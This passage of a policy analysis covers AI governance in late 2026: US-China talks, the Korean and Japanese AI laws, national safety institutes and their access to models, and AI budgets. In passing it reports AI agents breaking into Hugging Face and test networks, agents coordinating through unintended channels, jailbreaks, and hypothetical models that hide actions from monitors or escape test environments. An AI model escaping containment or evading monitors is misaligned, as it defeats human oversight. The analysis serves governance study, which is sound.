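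In Washington, Xi asked for safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported on 24 September. They still agreed to set up a channel on AI safety and, according to the White House, to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). The channel could be useful if, for example, an American AI agent hacked a Chinese hospital, because officials in Beijing would need to find out within hours whether it was an attack or an accident.

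The Shenzhen meeting used the broadest language but produced the least text. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump still rejected global regulation. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the day after the meeting that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

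The broadcaster VOA found no mention of that agreement in the written statements released after the talks. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. "Involved" could mean very little, since an officer who approves fifty targets a minute because a machine recommends them is still involved in each decision. The reported understanding also covers only armed forces, so it would not apply to a Chinese or American company that lost control of a model during testing.

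### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Its full title mentions both the development of AI and a foundation of trust, but most of the act's articles are about development. The Ministry of Science and ICT draws up a national plan every three years. The act lets the government support research, training data, data centres, regional clusters, small firms and exports. President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers.

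The duties fall into three groups. Companies must tell users when a service uses generative AI and must label deepfakes. Operators of "high-impact" AI, in fields such as energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, hiring and lending, must manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep records. The rules for high-impact AI are relevant to failures of critical systems, much like the EU's high-risk rules.

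The third group is aimed at frontier models. A developer whose model passes a threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry. The act does not list these risks, so pathogens or escape from human control would count only if a guideline or an official included them.

The ministry's decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in training, ten times the EU's figure. Two more conditions apply: the model must use the most advanced technology, and its risks must be able to affect people's lives, safety or basic rights widely and seriously. Korean developers' models are far below the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a fragment of text), so a model with 33 billion active parameters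 and 10 trillion tokens of training data would need about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 2% of the threshold.

In January 2026 the ministry said that no model in South Korea or abroad currently met the criteria. The computing threshold alone does not easily explain this, since Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. The ministry could still reach that conclusion under the two further conditions. But the models of late 2026 are much more capable than Grok 4, and some have broken into well-defended test networks, so it would be hard to argue that none of them is advanced or risky enough.

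South Korea's penalties are small. If a developer breaks the frontier duties, the minister can investigate and order it to stop or correct the violation. The developer can be fined only if it ignores the order, and the maximum is 30 million won (about $20,000), far below the EU's turnover-based fines. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the act took effect, and to investigate during that time only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights.

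There are fair reasons for a grace period, since small companies had little time between the final decree and the start date, and many didn't know whether their products counted as high-impact. These reasons don't apply to the frontier duties, which would cover a few of the world's richest companies. Most of those companies have already promised to do similar things in Europe.

### Japan's law without penalties

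Japan started from a different problem, the low use of AI. In a government survey for the 2024 financial year, about 27% of Japanese respondents had used generative AI, compared with 69% in the United States and 81% in China. The AI Promotion Act, passed on 28 May 2025, was Japan's first law specifically on AI. It set up an AI Strategy Headquarters, which is led by the prime minister and includes every minister.

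The act acknowledges that improper use of AI could assist crime, leak personal information or infringe copyright, but it does not mention CBRN weapons or loss of control. Companies must try to use AI well and must cooperate with government policy. When AI harms people's rights, the government can study the case and give the companies guidance and advice. The act does not allow it to fine them or order them to withdraw a model.

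Suppose a laboratory in Tokyo finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Officials could ask for the test results and advise the company to delay release. A Japanese company would probably agree, because it will need its ministry's goodwill for years and Japanese officials have long governed industries through informal guidance. A foreign developer with a small office in Tokyo depends less on that goodwill, so it has less reason to comply.

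The cabinet adopted the basic plan under the act on 23 December 2025, aiming to make Japan the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI. Ministers wanted half the population, and eventually 80%, to use AI. The plan also provides for a larger safety institute, and guidelines issued that month contain voluntary risk-management measures for developers and users.

The government soon had reason to use its new powers. In January 2026, people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. The AI minister, Kimi Onoda, said the Cabinet Office had asked X, which ran Grok, to improve its safeguards, and that she would consider every option if it did not. X restricted the tool that month. Regulators in several other countries were also pressing X, so the episode does not show how well Japanese guidance works on its own.

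In November 2026 Japan signed the Paris Call, but its AI Promotion Act gives officials no means to enforce the safety standards that signatories promise to follow. Japanese law is firmer on cyberattacks, which are one part of the risk. A cyber defence act of May 2025, which takes effect in stages, requires operators of essential infrastructure to report attacks and allows the state to disable the attackers' servers.

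### Who decides when the aims conflict

| Country | Who promotes AI | Who sets the limits | Who settles a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | The NDRC, the industry ministry and others | Mainly the CAC, often jointly with the promoting bodies | The Communist Party leadership |
| South Korea | The science ministry | The science ministry, with other regulators in their own fields | In the first place, the science minister |
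| Japan | The AI Strategy Headquarters and individual ministries | The same bodies, through guidance | The prime minister, as head of the headquarters |

China separates growth and safety more than its single programme suggests, because the internet regulator does not answer to the planning agency. The 2023 rules are a rare visible case of the two sides disagreeing. In April the regulator alone published a draft that would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. Seven bodies, including the NDRC and the industry ministry, issued the final version in July. It required only effective measures to improve the data, and it exempted models that a company does not offer to the public. These changes mostly favoured growth. The exemption also matters for loss of control, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were under internal evaluation.

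Chinese authorities have ruled against companies many times, but the known cases concern content, labels and data. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that Beijing gave more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice". Official rhetoric on risk has since grown stronger.

South Korea's science ministry set the threshold and the grace period and took the view that no model qualified, and each choice favoured the industry. It was stricter about sovereign AI. A week before the act took effect, it eliminated Naver, one of the country's largest internet companies, from a state competition to build a Korean foundation model because Naver had used components of a Chinese model.

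South Korea's clearest decision against an AI product came from the Personal Information Protection Commission, which has no duty to promote the industry. In February 2025 it had new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek suspended over the app's handling of personal data. Downloads resumed about two months later. Although the issue was privacy, the case shows that a separate regulator could act quickly against a popular AI service.

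### Can a promoter regulate?

Japan's regulation of nuclear power is a good example for critics of the combined approach. Before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the country's nuclear safety agency was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the accident was man-made and that regulators had come to serve the interests of the companies they supervised. Japan created a separate nuclear regulator in 2012, a year after South Korea took nuclear safety away from its science ministry. For AI, both governments have again put safety under the bodies that promote the technology.

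Even without corruption, an official who has spent three years and several trillion won supporting a model's development will find it painful to stop the model a week before launch, and will look harder for reasons to think it is safe. Career ties add to the pressure. When the Korean act took effect, the science minister was Bae Kyung-hoon, who had led LG's AI research arm, and LG was one of the teams still competing for the ministry's support. The self-interest that is supposed to make promoters careful works best for accidents that are likely to happen soon, because a minister who expects to serve two years gains little from preventing a disaster that might happen in ten.

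*State of AI Governance, 2025* (Goswami, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared China, India, the United States and the European Union, and concluded that every major power in 2025 "chose innovation over accountability". This weakens the critics' case a little, because it implies that the bias towards growth does not depend on which office regulates AI. The United States has no ministry promoting AI in the way South Korea's does, yet its federal government imposed fewer duties on frontier developers than South Korea did.

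Defenders can also reply that an independent regulator needs people who understand the technology, and in a small field most of them already work for the companies or the ministry that promotes AI. On this view, Bae's background is an advantage. A new agency might take years to hire staff and, without control over subsidies or processors, might have trouble getting companies to respond to its requests. Another advantage of Japan's arrangement is that a conflict can go straight to the prime minister, who can overrule a ministry and answers to voters for the result.

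The Korean ministry could still keep its experts and budget if an outside body decided whether a model had passed its tests, as the nuclear commission now does for reactors. The ministry's intentions will become clearer in 2027. The promised year without fines ends on 22 January 2027, and officials will have to decide whether to extend it and whether to keep saying that no model in the world is covered.

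## What safety institutes do for industrial policy

South Korea's science ministry, which both promotes AI and sets limits on it, also oversees the country's safety institute. Many governments now have a safety institute, and most have placed it close to the officials in charge of growth. An institute could act as a check by giving ministers the evidence they need to hold back a dangerous model. It could also serve the growth agenda by reassuring customers and attracting companies. As of early December 2026, the public evidence fits the second role better. Institutes have found flaws that developers then fixed, but there is no public case of an institute delaying a frontier model.

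### Eight designs

None of these eight institutes has its own legal power to make a developer hand over a model or to stop a release. They differ mainly in their resources and in how early they see new models.

| Institute | Founded | Host | Staff and money | Access to models | Present job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AI Security Institute | November 2023 | The science department | More than 100 technical staff; £100m to start, and £120m in the October 2026 package | Before release, by voluntary agreement | Tests for serious security risks, research, technical standards |
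| United States: CAISI | November 2023 | NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency | A small staff; up to $10m from Congress for 2024 | Before release, by voluntary agreement with five large developers | Tests for national security risks, voluntary standards, study of foreign models |
| France: INESIA | January 2025 | The defence and security secretariat and the enterprise directorate | No legal body of its own; four existing institutions supply the experts | Joint tests with other institutes | Coordination of French research and evaluation |
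| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced January 2025 | The IndiaAI Mission | 20 crore rupees (about $2.5m) for the Mission's whole safety pillar | None yet | Planned research, testing methods and advice |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | A public agency for information technology | About 30 staff in 2025, with a plan to expand | Cooperation agreement with Anthropic; joint tests | Evaluation methods and guidance for companies |
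| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | ETRI, a state research institute | About 30 staff planned for its first full year | Consortium with Korean companies and universities; joint tests | Risk research and support for Korean developers |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | The Digital Trust Centre at a university | S$50m (about $37m) for the centre | Joint tests | Testing, safe model design and checks on AI-generated content |
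| China: AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | No single host; a network of laboratories, universities and state bodies | Members supply the experts | Members test their own models and public ones | Research, advice and contact with foreign experts |

Budgets are hard to compare because several institutes borrow staff from their hosts. Bloomberg has described the British institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The Indian institute's budget is about 0.2% of the IndiaAI Mission's original budget.

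The American body is in a much weaker position than its access suggests. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as "tiny" and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its last director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In June, a House committee had advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*). A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to close the centre or change its purpose.

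In January 2025, India's IT minister announced an AI safety institute with a central hub and with universities and other partners doing the research. National guidelines assigned it tasks that November. But Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion article of 1 October, treated India as still lacking an institute and warned that if India waited, other countries would define AI safety for the developing world.

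Six days later, Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reported remarks that explain the contradiction. Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, said the Mission would add to its thirteen safety projects after the "formal constitution" of the institute. India therefore had a plan, a name and some research, but had not formally established the institute. At the same event, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that the country had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". A chatbot that refuses to help with a pathogen in English may answer the same question in Marathi, and a foreign institute has little reason to test for this.

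China's association includes some of the country's best AI researchers, but the internet regulator and its assessors run the compulsory tests. The association is most useful for giving foreign institutes someone to talk to.

### What the new names changed

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the British institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. The institute's original plan had covered misuse, loss of control and harms to society, including biased output. Kyle said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications.

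The institute's mandate therefore no longer covered bias, a loss for people worried about algorithmic discrimination, but its work on catastrophic risk did not shrink. It continued to work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and it kept some research on society. In December 2025, for example, researchers from the institute and several universities published a study of how AI chatbots change political opinions, with about 77,000 participants. The institute also expanded its work in two areas. It set up a team with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million international fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control.

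The American change was larger. The US AI Safety Institute had said it worked on risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The new mandate kept voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It dropped individual rights and added assessing the AI of foreign adversaries and resisting "burdensome" foreign rules on American technology, both of which belong to trade policy as much as to safety.

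Some of the institute's work changed before its name did. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to the institute's outside partners and asked them to reduce "ideological bias". The institute's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued after the name change, and Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026. The institute also did more studies of Chinese models. Publication has since declined more than testing. The White House's voluntary testing framework, which officials finalised in August, was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

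By November the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reporting there could make the centre's findings more influential, since their readers could act on them quickly, but it also makes it harder for a scientist to deliver a result that the president's staff would rather not hear.

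Ten members, including Kenya and the European Union, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 the network also changed its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes a method instead of a purpose, and the Trump administration could support that method without endorsing "safety".

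The network's most concrete work is joint testing, which began under the old name. In an exercise published in July 2025, several members tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of private information and cyber risks in a number of languages. Joint tests let a small institute learn from a larger one and show where two laboratories get different answers to the same question. They could also help developers commercially. If ten countries accepted the same test, a developer could test a product once and sell it in all ten. The network has not reached that point, and none of its members has to act on a bad result.

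### How an institute helps a growth strategy

The simplest way safety institutes help industrial policy is by giving firms assurance that makes them more willing to buy AI. In September 2024, Japan's institute published a guide to evaluating the safety of systems based on large language models, covering problems such as toxic output, privacy and security. An insurer that wants a chatbot for claims, for example, can use the guide as a checklist instead of writing its own. This probably helps adoption, although nobody has measured by how much. The guide does less to address catastrophic risk, because the insurer's tests would not show whether the underlying model could plan an attack on the power grid.

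South Korea's government was unusually frank that its AI safety institute was meant to help industry. When the institute opened, its director said that it was not a regulator and would help Korean companies by reducing risks that held back their competitiveness abroad.

An institute also gives its government something to bargain with. A developer gets free testing from specialists who may find a flaw before criminals do, and the government learns what attackers might soon be able to use. The clearest example came in autumn 2026, when British officials pressed the laboratories and the US government to preserve early access to models. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the talks had run from a royal gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York. He confirmed on 12 October that the institute was testing new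 models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Few countries of Britain's size could have asked for early access, and the companies would have had little reason to agree without the institute's expertise.

The third benefit is talent. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with drawing leading technical people into government despite lower pay. It also describes a cluster of organisations that has grown around the institute and the Bletchley summit, in an assurance industry with 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year of economic output. The institute is not responsible for most of this. Faculty AI, one of the paper's examples, began in 2014, nine years before the institute.

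People also move the other way. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, gave evidence to MPs in October as co-founder of another organisation, Resolution. Lord Booth-Smith, who was Rishi Sunak's chief of staff when Sunak founded the institute, represented Anthropic at the same hearing. *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists Irving and Booth-Smith as witnesses. Matt Clifford, who wrote Britain's AI growth plan, took a senior role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funder. In a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the committee chair Chi Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. Such moves spread scarce knowledge, but they also leave the state and the companies it tests often depending on the same small group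 of people.

Standards can favour domestic industry, as in CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In September 2025 the centre reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance and security. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, when testers used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting round safeguards). Lutnick presented the results as proof of American dominance and of the danger of relying on foreign AI.

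In late 2024, the US AI Safety Institute published joint reports with its British counterpart on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. After it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its best-known reports were about Chinese competitors. Their security findings may be sound, and companies choosing a model should want to know them, but the choice of what to test and publicise was industrial policy.

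Britain's institute gives away Inspect, a software tool for running evaluations that other institutes and independent testers already use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that if Inspect became the industry standard, British testing firms would benefit from a local workforce trained on it and close contact with its developers. They cite a government calculation that the assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year with the right help. The industry would have to grow almost twentyfold to reach that, so the figure is better read as an ambition than a forecast. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan said that the institute would play a significant role in shaping a shared understanding of technical standards.

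Institutes also advise ministers, and in this role they come closest to acting as a check. The British directors sent their warning of 29 November directly to the prime minister, which an institute that existed only to promote the industry would probably not have done. But ministers still make the decisions, and so far they have responded mainly with defences and diplomacy.

These functions can conflict. A hospital deciding whether to buy a system can use a test result only if it is published, but publishing a harsh result may make the developer less willing to share its next model. CAISSI now has access to many of the leading developers' models but no longer publishes its research, so it can do little to reassure the public.

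### Access depends on goodwill

British MPs worried about voluntary access before the incidents of 2026. In 2024 a Commons committee raised reports that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, according to Computer Weekly. Relations later improved, and in a debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, a minister praised the institute for engaging with all the frontier companies before deployment, including Anthropic over its Mythos model.

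In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations and withheld it from the British institute. It was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", as Stan reports.

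That order is reasonable on security grounds, because if a model can find unknown security flaws in widely used software, each new organisation that holds it adds some risk of a leak. But British hospitals use much of the same software as American ones, and the delay kept the model from some of the people best able to warn the British hospitals.

The White House had reversed its decision by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count seventeen days without access. British law had not changed during that time, and nothing would prevent another interruption.

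The episode showed that the British institute depends on the US government as well as on the companies. Earlier critics, such as Matt Davies in 2024, had mostly worried about the companies. An Anthropic executive might want to work with the institute and still refuse it access, because the US government controls the company's exports and buys its products. CAISI cannot compel access either, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which has power over exports, so a developer would think hard before refusing it.

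The need for developers' goodwill could also influence what testers report. Suppose British testers find two days before a launch that a model can hide its actions from a monitoring system. They could publish at once, but they will want access to the same company's next model in three months. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies relied on fees from the banks whose products they rated, and many gave high ratings to bad products. The institute relies on developers for access to models rather than for fees. There is no public evidence that it has softened a finding, and its December report on OpenAI's Astra models was unflattering. Still, a government should not leave its main source of evidence exposed to that pressure.

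### Should the British institute have statutory powers?

The interruption gave MPs a new reason to ask whether the law should guarantee access. On 13 October the business committee questioned policy executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and then Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors. Ten days later, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

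The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) identifies ten gaps in British law and policy, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment. The MPs point out that the institute is not a regulator, and add that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or "action when public and company safety assessments differ".

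The last of these is the most serious. A developer that agrees with the institute that a model is dangerous will probably fix it without a law, but if they disagree, the developer currently decides what to do.

The committee also supports growth. It shares ministers' view that adoption depends on trust, and thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance. It wants to protect the voluntary cooperation that the institute's work relies on while making up for its weaknesses.

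Opponents of compulsion fear that this combination would fail because an institute with a legal right to models could lose much of the cooperation that makes testing them useful. A good test needs more than a copy of the model. Testers may also want a version without safeguards, records of the model's internal reasoning, or time with the engineers who built it. A company may share these with researchers it trusts. If a regulator demanded them, the company's lawyers might hand over only what the statute required, and its engineers might stop talking freely for fear of prompting a fine.

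Companies could also respond by launching late in Britain or not at all, as Meta did with some of its models in the EU. The law might not cover the most important models either. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so a duty to submit models before selling them in Britain would not have applied to it. A broader duty might have forced Anthropic to choose between a British order and a White House request.

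The point about candour is the strongest of these, but it bears more on how to design a legal power than on whether to have one. Parliament could give the power to a separate regulator and keep the institute as its technical adviser. It could also allow the power to be used only after a company had refused a reasonable request, so that most testing would continue by agreement, as it does now. The European Commission has had the power to demand access since August 2026, so the large developers already have to plan for one such authority.

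A reserve power would not solve the problem of September, because a British statute cannot overrule the White House. Britain would need an agreement with the United States, perhaps one in which each government promises the other's testers early access to models built in its own country. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) makes a similar proposal from the American side, for a security review agency set up by Congress with a path to mutual recognition between allies.

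Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access. They propose that it support the British assurance industry, help set requirements for testing firms that work on critical infrastructure, and lead research into subjects such as how to trace the actions of AI agents. This work would be useful and would continue even if there were another dispute with Washington. It would also make the institute more of an industrial policy body. They acknowledge that supporting the industry would require a political decision to widen the institute's mandate. An institute that promotes British testing firms should not also be the only judge of whether their tests are good enough.

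The government has not chosen an intervention. In a letter to the committee's chair on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which includes statutory powers.

### How to recognise a check

An institute acts as a check when its findings lead a developer or minister to act against their original wishes. The best evidence would be a dated record showing, for example, that testers reported an agent could escape its test environment, that the company postponed a launch planned for later that week, and that it released the model a month later with new controls the testers had examined. It would also count if ministers refused to subsidise a data centre until its tenant had fixed a fault.

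Good evidence shows that safety institutes have led developers to make smaller changes. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Britain's institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have described changing safeguards after its reports. These corrections made the products safer, but the companies wanted the flaws found and fixing them took little time. The cases therefore don't show what would happen if a developer thought a finding was wrong or too expensive to act on.

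The strongest intervention so far came through licensing rather than a safety institute. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, and the company concluded that it had to switch both models off for everyone. According to Rasser, security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told the treasury secretary. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

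Public access to Fable 5 resumed on 30 June, after the Commerce Department gave permission (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). The developer had added a new classifier, a filter that detects dangerous requests, which blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The government's halt of a frontier model and the developer's changes before its return are better evidence of risk being put ahead of growth than anything a safety institute has publicly achieved.

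The episode is poor evidence of a working system, though. The alarm came from another company, the legal basis was uncertain, and a customer soon sued. Rasser also notes that the Pentagon and Anthropic had been in a bitter dispute since March, which made it hard for outsiders to tell whether the motive was security or politics. An institute with a clear mandate could have tested Amazon's claim, published what it safely could and recommended a narrower remedy, such as switching off the affected features while Anthropic built the filter.

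Less formal pressure is even harder to assess. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, July 2026) reports that the administration asked OpenAI to restrict its release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases. If both statements are true, the government can alter a release without taking responsibility for the decision.

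Some of the institutes' checks on developers may also have gone unreported, since a company that delays a model after a bad test has little reason to publicize it. An institute could keep the details confidential and still publish a yearly count of the serious problems it reported before release, how many the developers fixed in time, and how many launches went ahead over its objections. The last number would be the most useful, because it would show whether developers heed the institute's warnings when doing so is inconvenient. A government could publish it without a new law.

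## Do budgets and powers match the words?

Budgets and powers mostly do not match the words. Britain, the United States, France, India, China and Japan have each named at least one catastrophic risk in an official text or an international declaration. Only Britain has published substantial sums for dealing with such risks, and only the United States is known to have interrupted public access to a leading model because of one, for eighteen days in June 2026. Several research groups have compared national strategies by coding their text, but most did not look for catastrophic risk, so a fair comparison also needs budgets and laws.

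### How researchers have coded the strategies

Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, a 2026 article for LSE Business Review, compared the strategies of 56 countries. They took each country's most recent flagship document and scored it on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They did not score by keyword, so two texts with different vocabulary could still come out alike. Sorting the countries by their scores produced four groups:

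| Main emphasis | Some of the members |
|---|---|
| Balanced, leaning towards ethics and regulation | France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, Saudi Arabia |
| Growth, with climate and data | United States, Britain, Italy, Brazil, Bangladesh |
| Balanced, leaning towards the economy and public services | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia |
| Little on any theme | United Arab Emirates, Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi |

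None of the eight themes isolates catastrophic risk, so a law on biased hiring software and a law on models that help people make pathogens would both count towards regulation. The country groups are also a poor guide to what governments do about catastrophic risk. Finland's strategy has little on any theme, yet Finland launched the September 2026 declaration on keeping AI under human control. France and South Korea are in the same group, but a frontier developer that breaks the rules risks a far larger fine in France, under EU law, than in South Korea.

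Documents from the same country can also fall into different groups. Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 Action Plan for the United States. They think the legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country in a different group, although they give no scores for the later text. The choice of document matters even more for catastrophic risk. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 has pages on loss of control, while its "AI Plus" programme has nothing on the subject.

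A larger study by Faveri and Bhasin (2026), *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, covered 74 national strategies available in English, including earlier ones. They listed the themes they found and recorded whether each one appeared in each strategy. Support for research appeared in 71 strategies and ethical use of AI in 68. Becoming a leader in AI was a goal in 59, human rights in 23 and national security in 15.

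Faveri and Bhasin's list of codes includes "Ensure Safety and Security" and "Safe and Responsible AI", but nothing specific to frontier models or catastrophe. Because the codes came from the strategies themselves, this suggests that catastrophic risk was not a common theme, though some strategies may have mentioned it. Part of the explanation is that 46 of the 74 strategies date from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT. Faveri and Bhasin propose adding AI safety frameworks to the list in future work.

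A code that records only whether a strategy mentions catastrophic risk also gives one sentence the same weight as a chapter. The invented country of Arvenia, whose strategy has a single warning on page 71, would get the same mark as a country that built its whole strategy around that risk.

The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), from Yi Zeng and colleagues at research institutes in Beijing, is a rare attempt to rate existential risk separately. It covers 40 countries and has six parts, one of them on planning to prevent existential risks. Government planning makes up 60% of that part, and Zeng's team marked it absent for all 40 countries. The part counted so little toward the total that the United States still scored 76 out of 100, the highest of any country, followed by Britain with 74.6 and China with 72.7.

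The index's rating of "absent" was harsh on Britain even in February 2025, when the country's institute was already studying loss of control. It was fairer as a judgement of formal plans, which the index tried to measure. Several governments have since said and done more, so the result is a useful starting point but doesn't describe late 2026.

### What word counts miss

Counting words can show what a government chose to discuss, and omissions can also be informative. In *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*, Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) examined official documents from eleven countries and the EU and found that none used the term "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI with abilities at or above human level in all areas.

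Word frequencies are harder to interpret. In the same study, "risk" made up 0.74% of the words in the British text and 0.05% in the Chinese one. The Chinese percentages are all multiples of about 0.046%, which suggests that the text had only about 2,200 words and used "risk" once. By then, China's internet regulator had warned in a different document that a future AI might compete with humans for control. Koundouri and colleagues listed China's safety controls as content censorship and output monitoring.

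Software that reads for meaning can also misjudge what a document covers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents, most of them American, on their coverage of a long list of risks for its *MIT AI Governance Map*. Privacy, transparency and the security of AI systems were among the best-covered subjects. Risks from interactions between AI agents were among the least covered. A few months later, hundreds of agents coordinated through channels nobody had intended. But the Initiative warns that the model tended to find coverage wherever a text used the language of governance.

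A thorough strategy may not survive a change of government either. In December 2023, Desouza reported in *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* that the United States had one of the most complete strategies, but cautioned that its execution remained to be seen. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

### The IndiaAI Mission, line by line

India's AI budget has a line called "Safe & Trusted AI", which a word count would record as a commitment to safety. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), an answer to a parliamentary question on 20 December 2024, gives the official breakdown. The cabinet's announcement, PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, gives the same total. The money covers five years, and a crore is ten million.

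| Component | Crore rupees | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Total | 10,371.92 | 100% |

The IndiaAI Mission allocated ₹20.46 crore of its ₹10,371.92 crore budget to Safe and Trusted AI, or about one rupee in every 507. It set aside five times as much for overheads and contingency.

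The share for catastrophic risk is smaller still. The ministry's answer lists the first eight projects under the safety heading, and most of their titles concern bias, fairness, privacy, explanation or the auditing of algorithms. One, at the National Institute of Technology Raipur, aims to reduce bias in health care. Two projects might bear on catastrophic risk. The Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur is working on machine unlearning, which removes selected information from a trained model and could in principle remove knowledge of pathogens. The other project includes risk assessment for large language models. No title mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

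These are the 2024 allocations. The government has since raised its target for AI chips and supported more safety projects, so final spending may differ. But safety funding would have to grow tenfold, with everything else unchanged, to reach even 2% of the total.

### Ratios elsewhere, and how far to trust them

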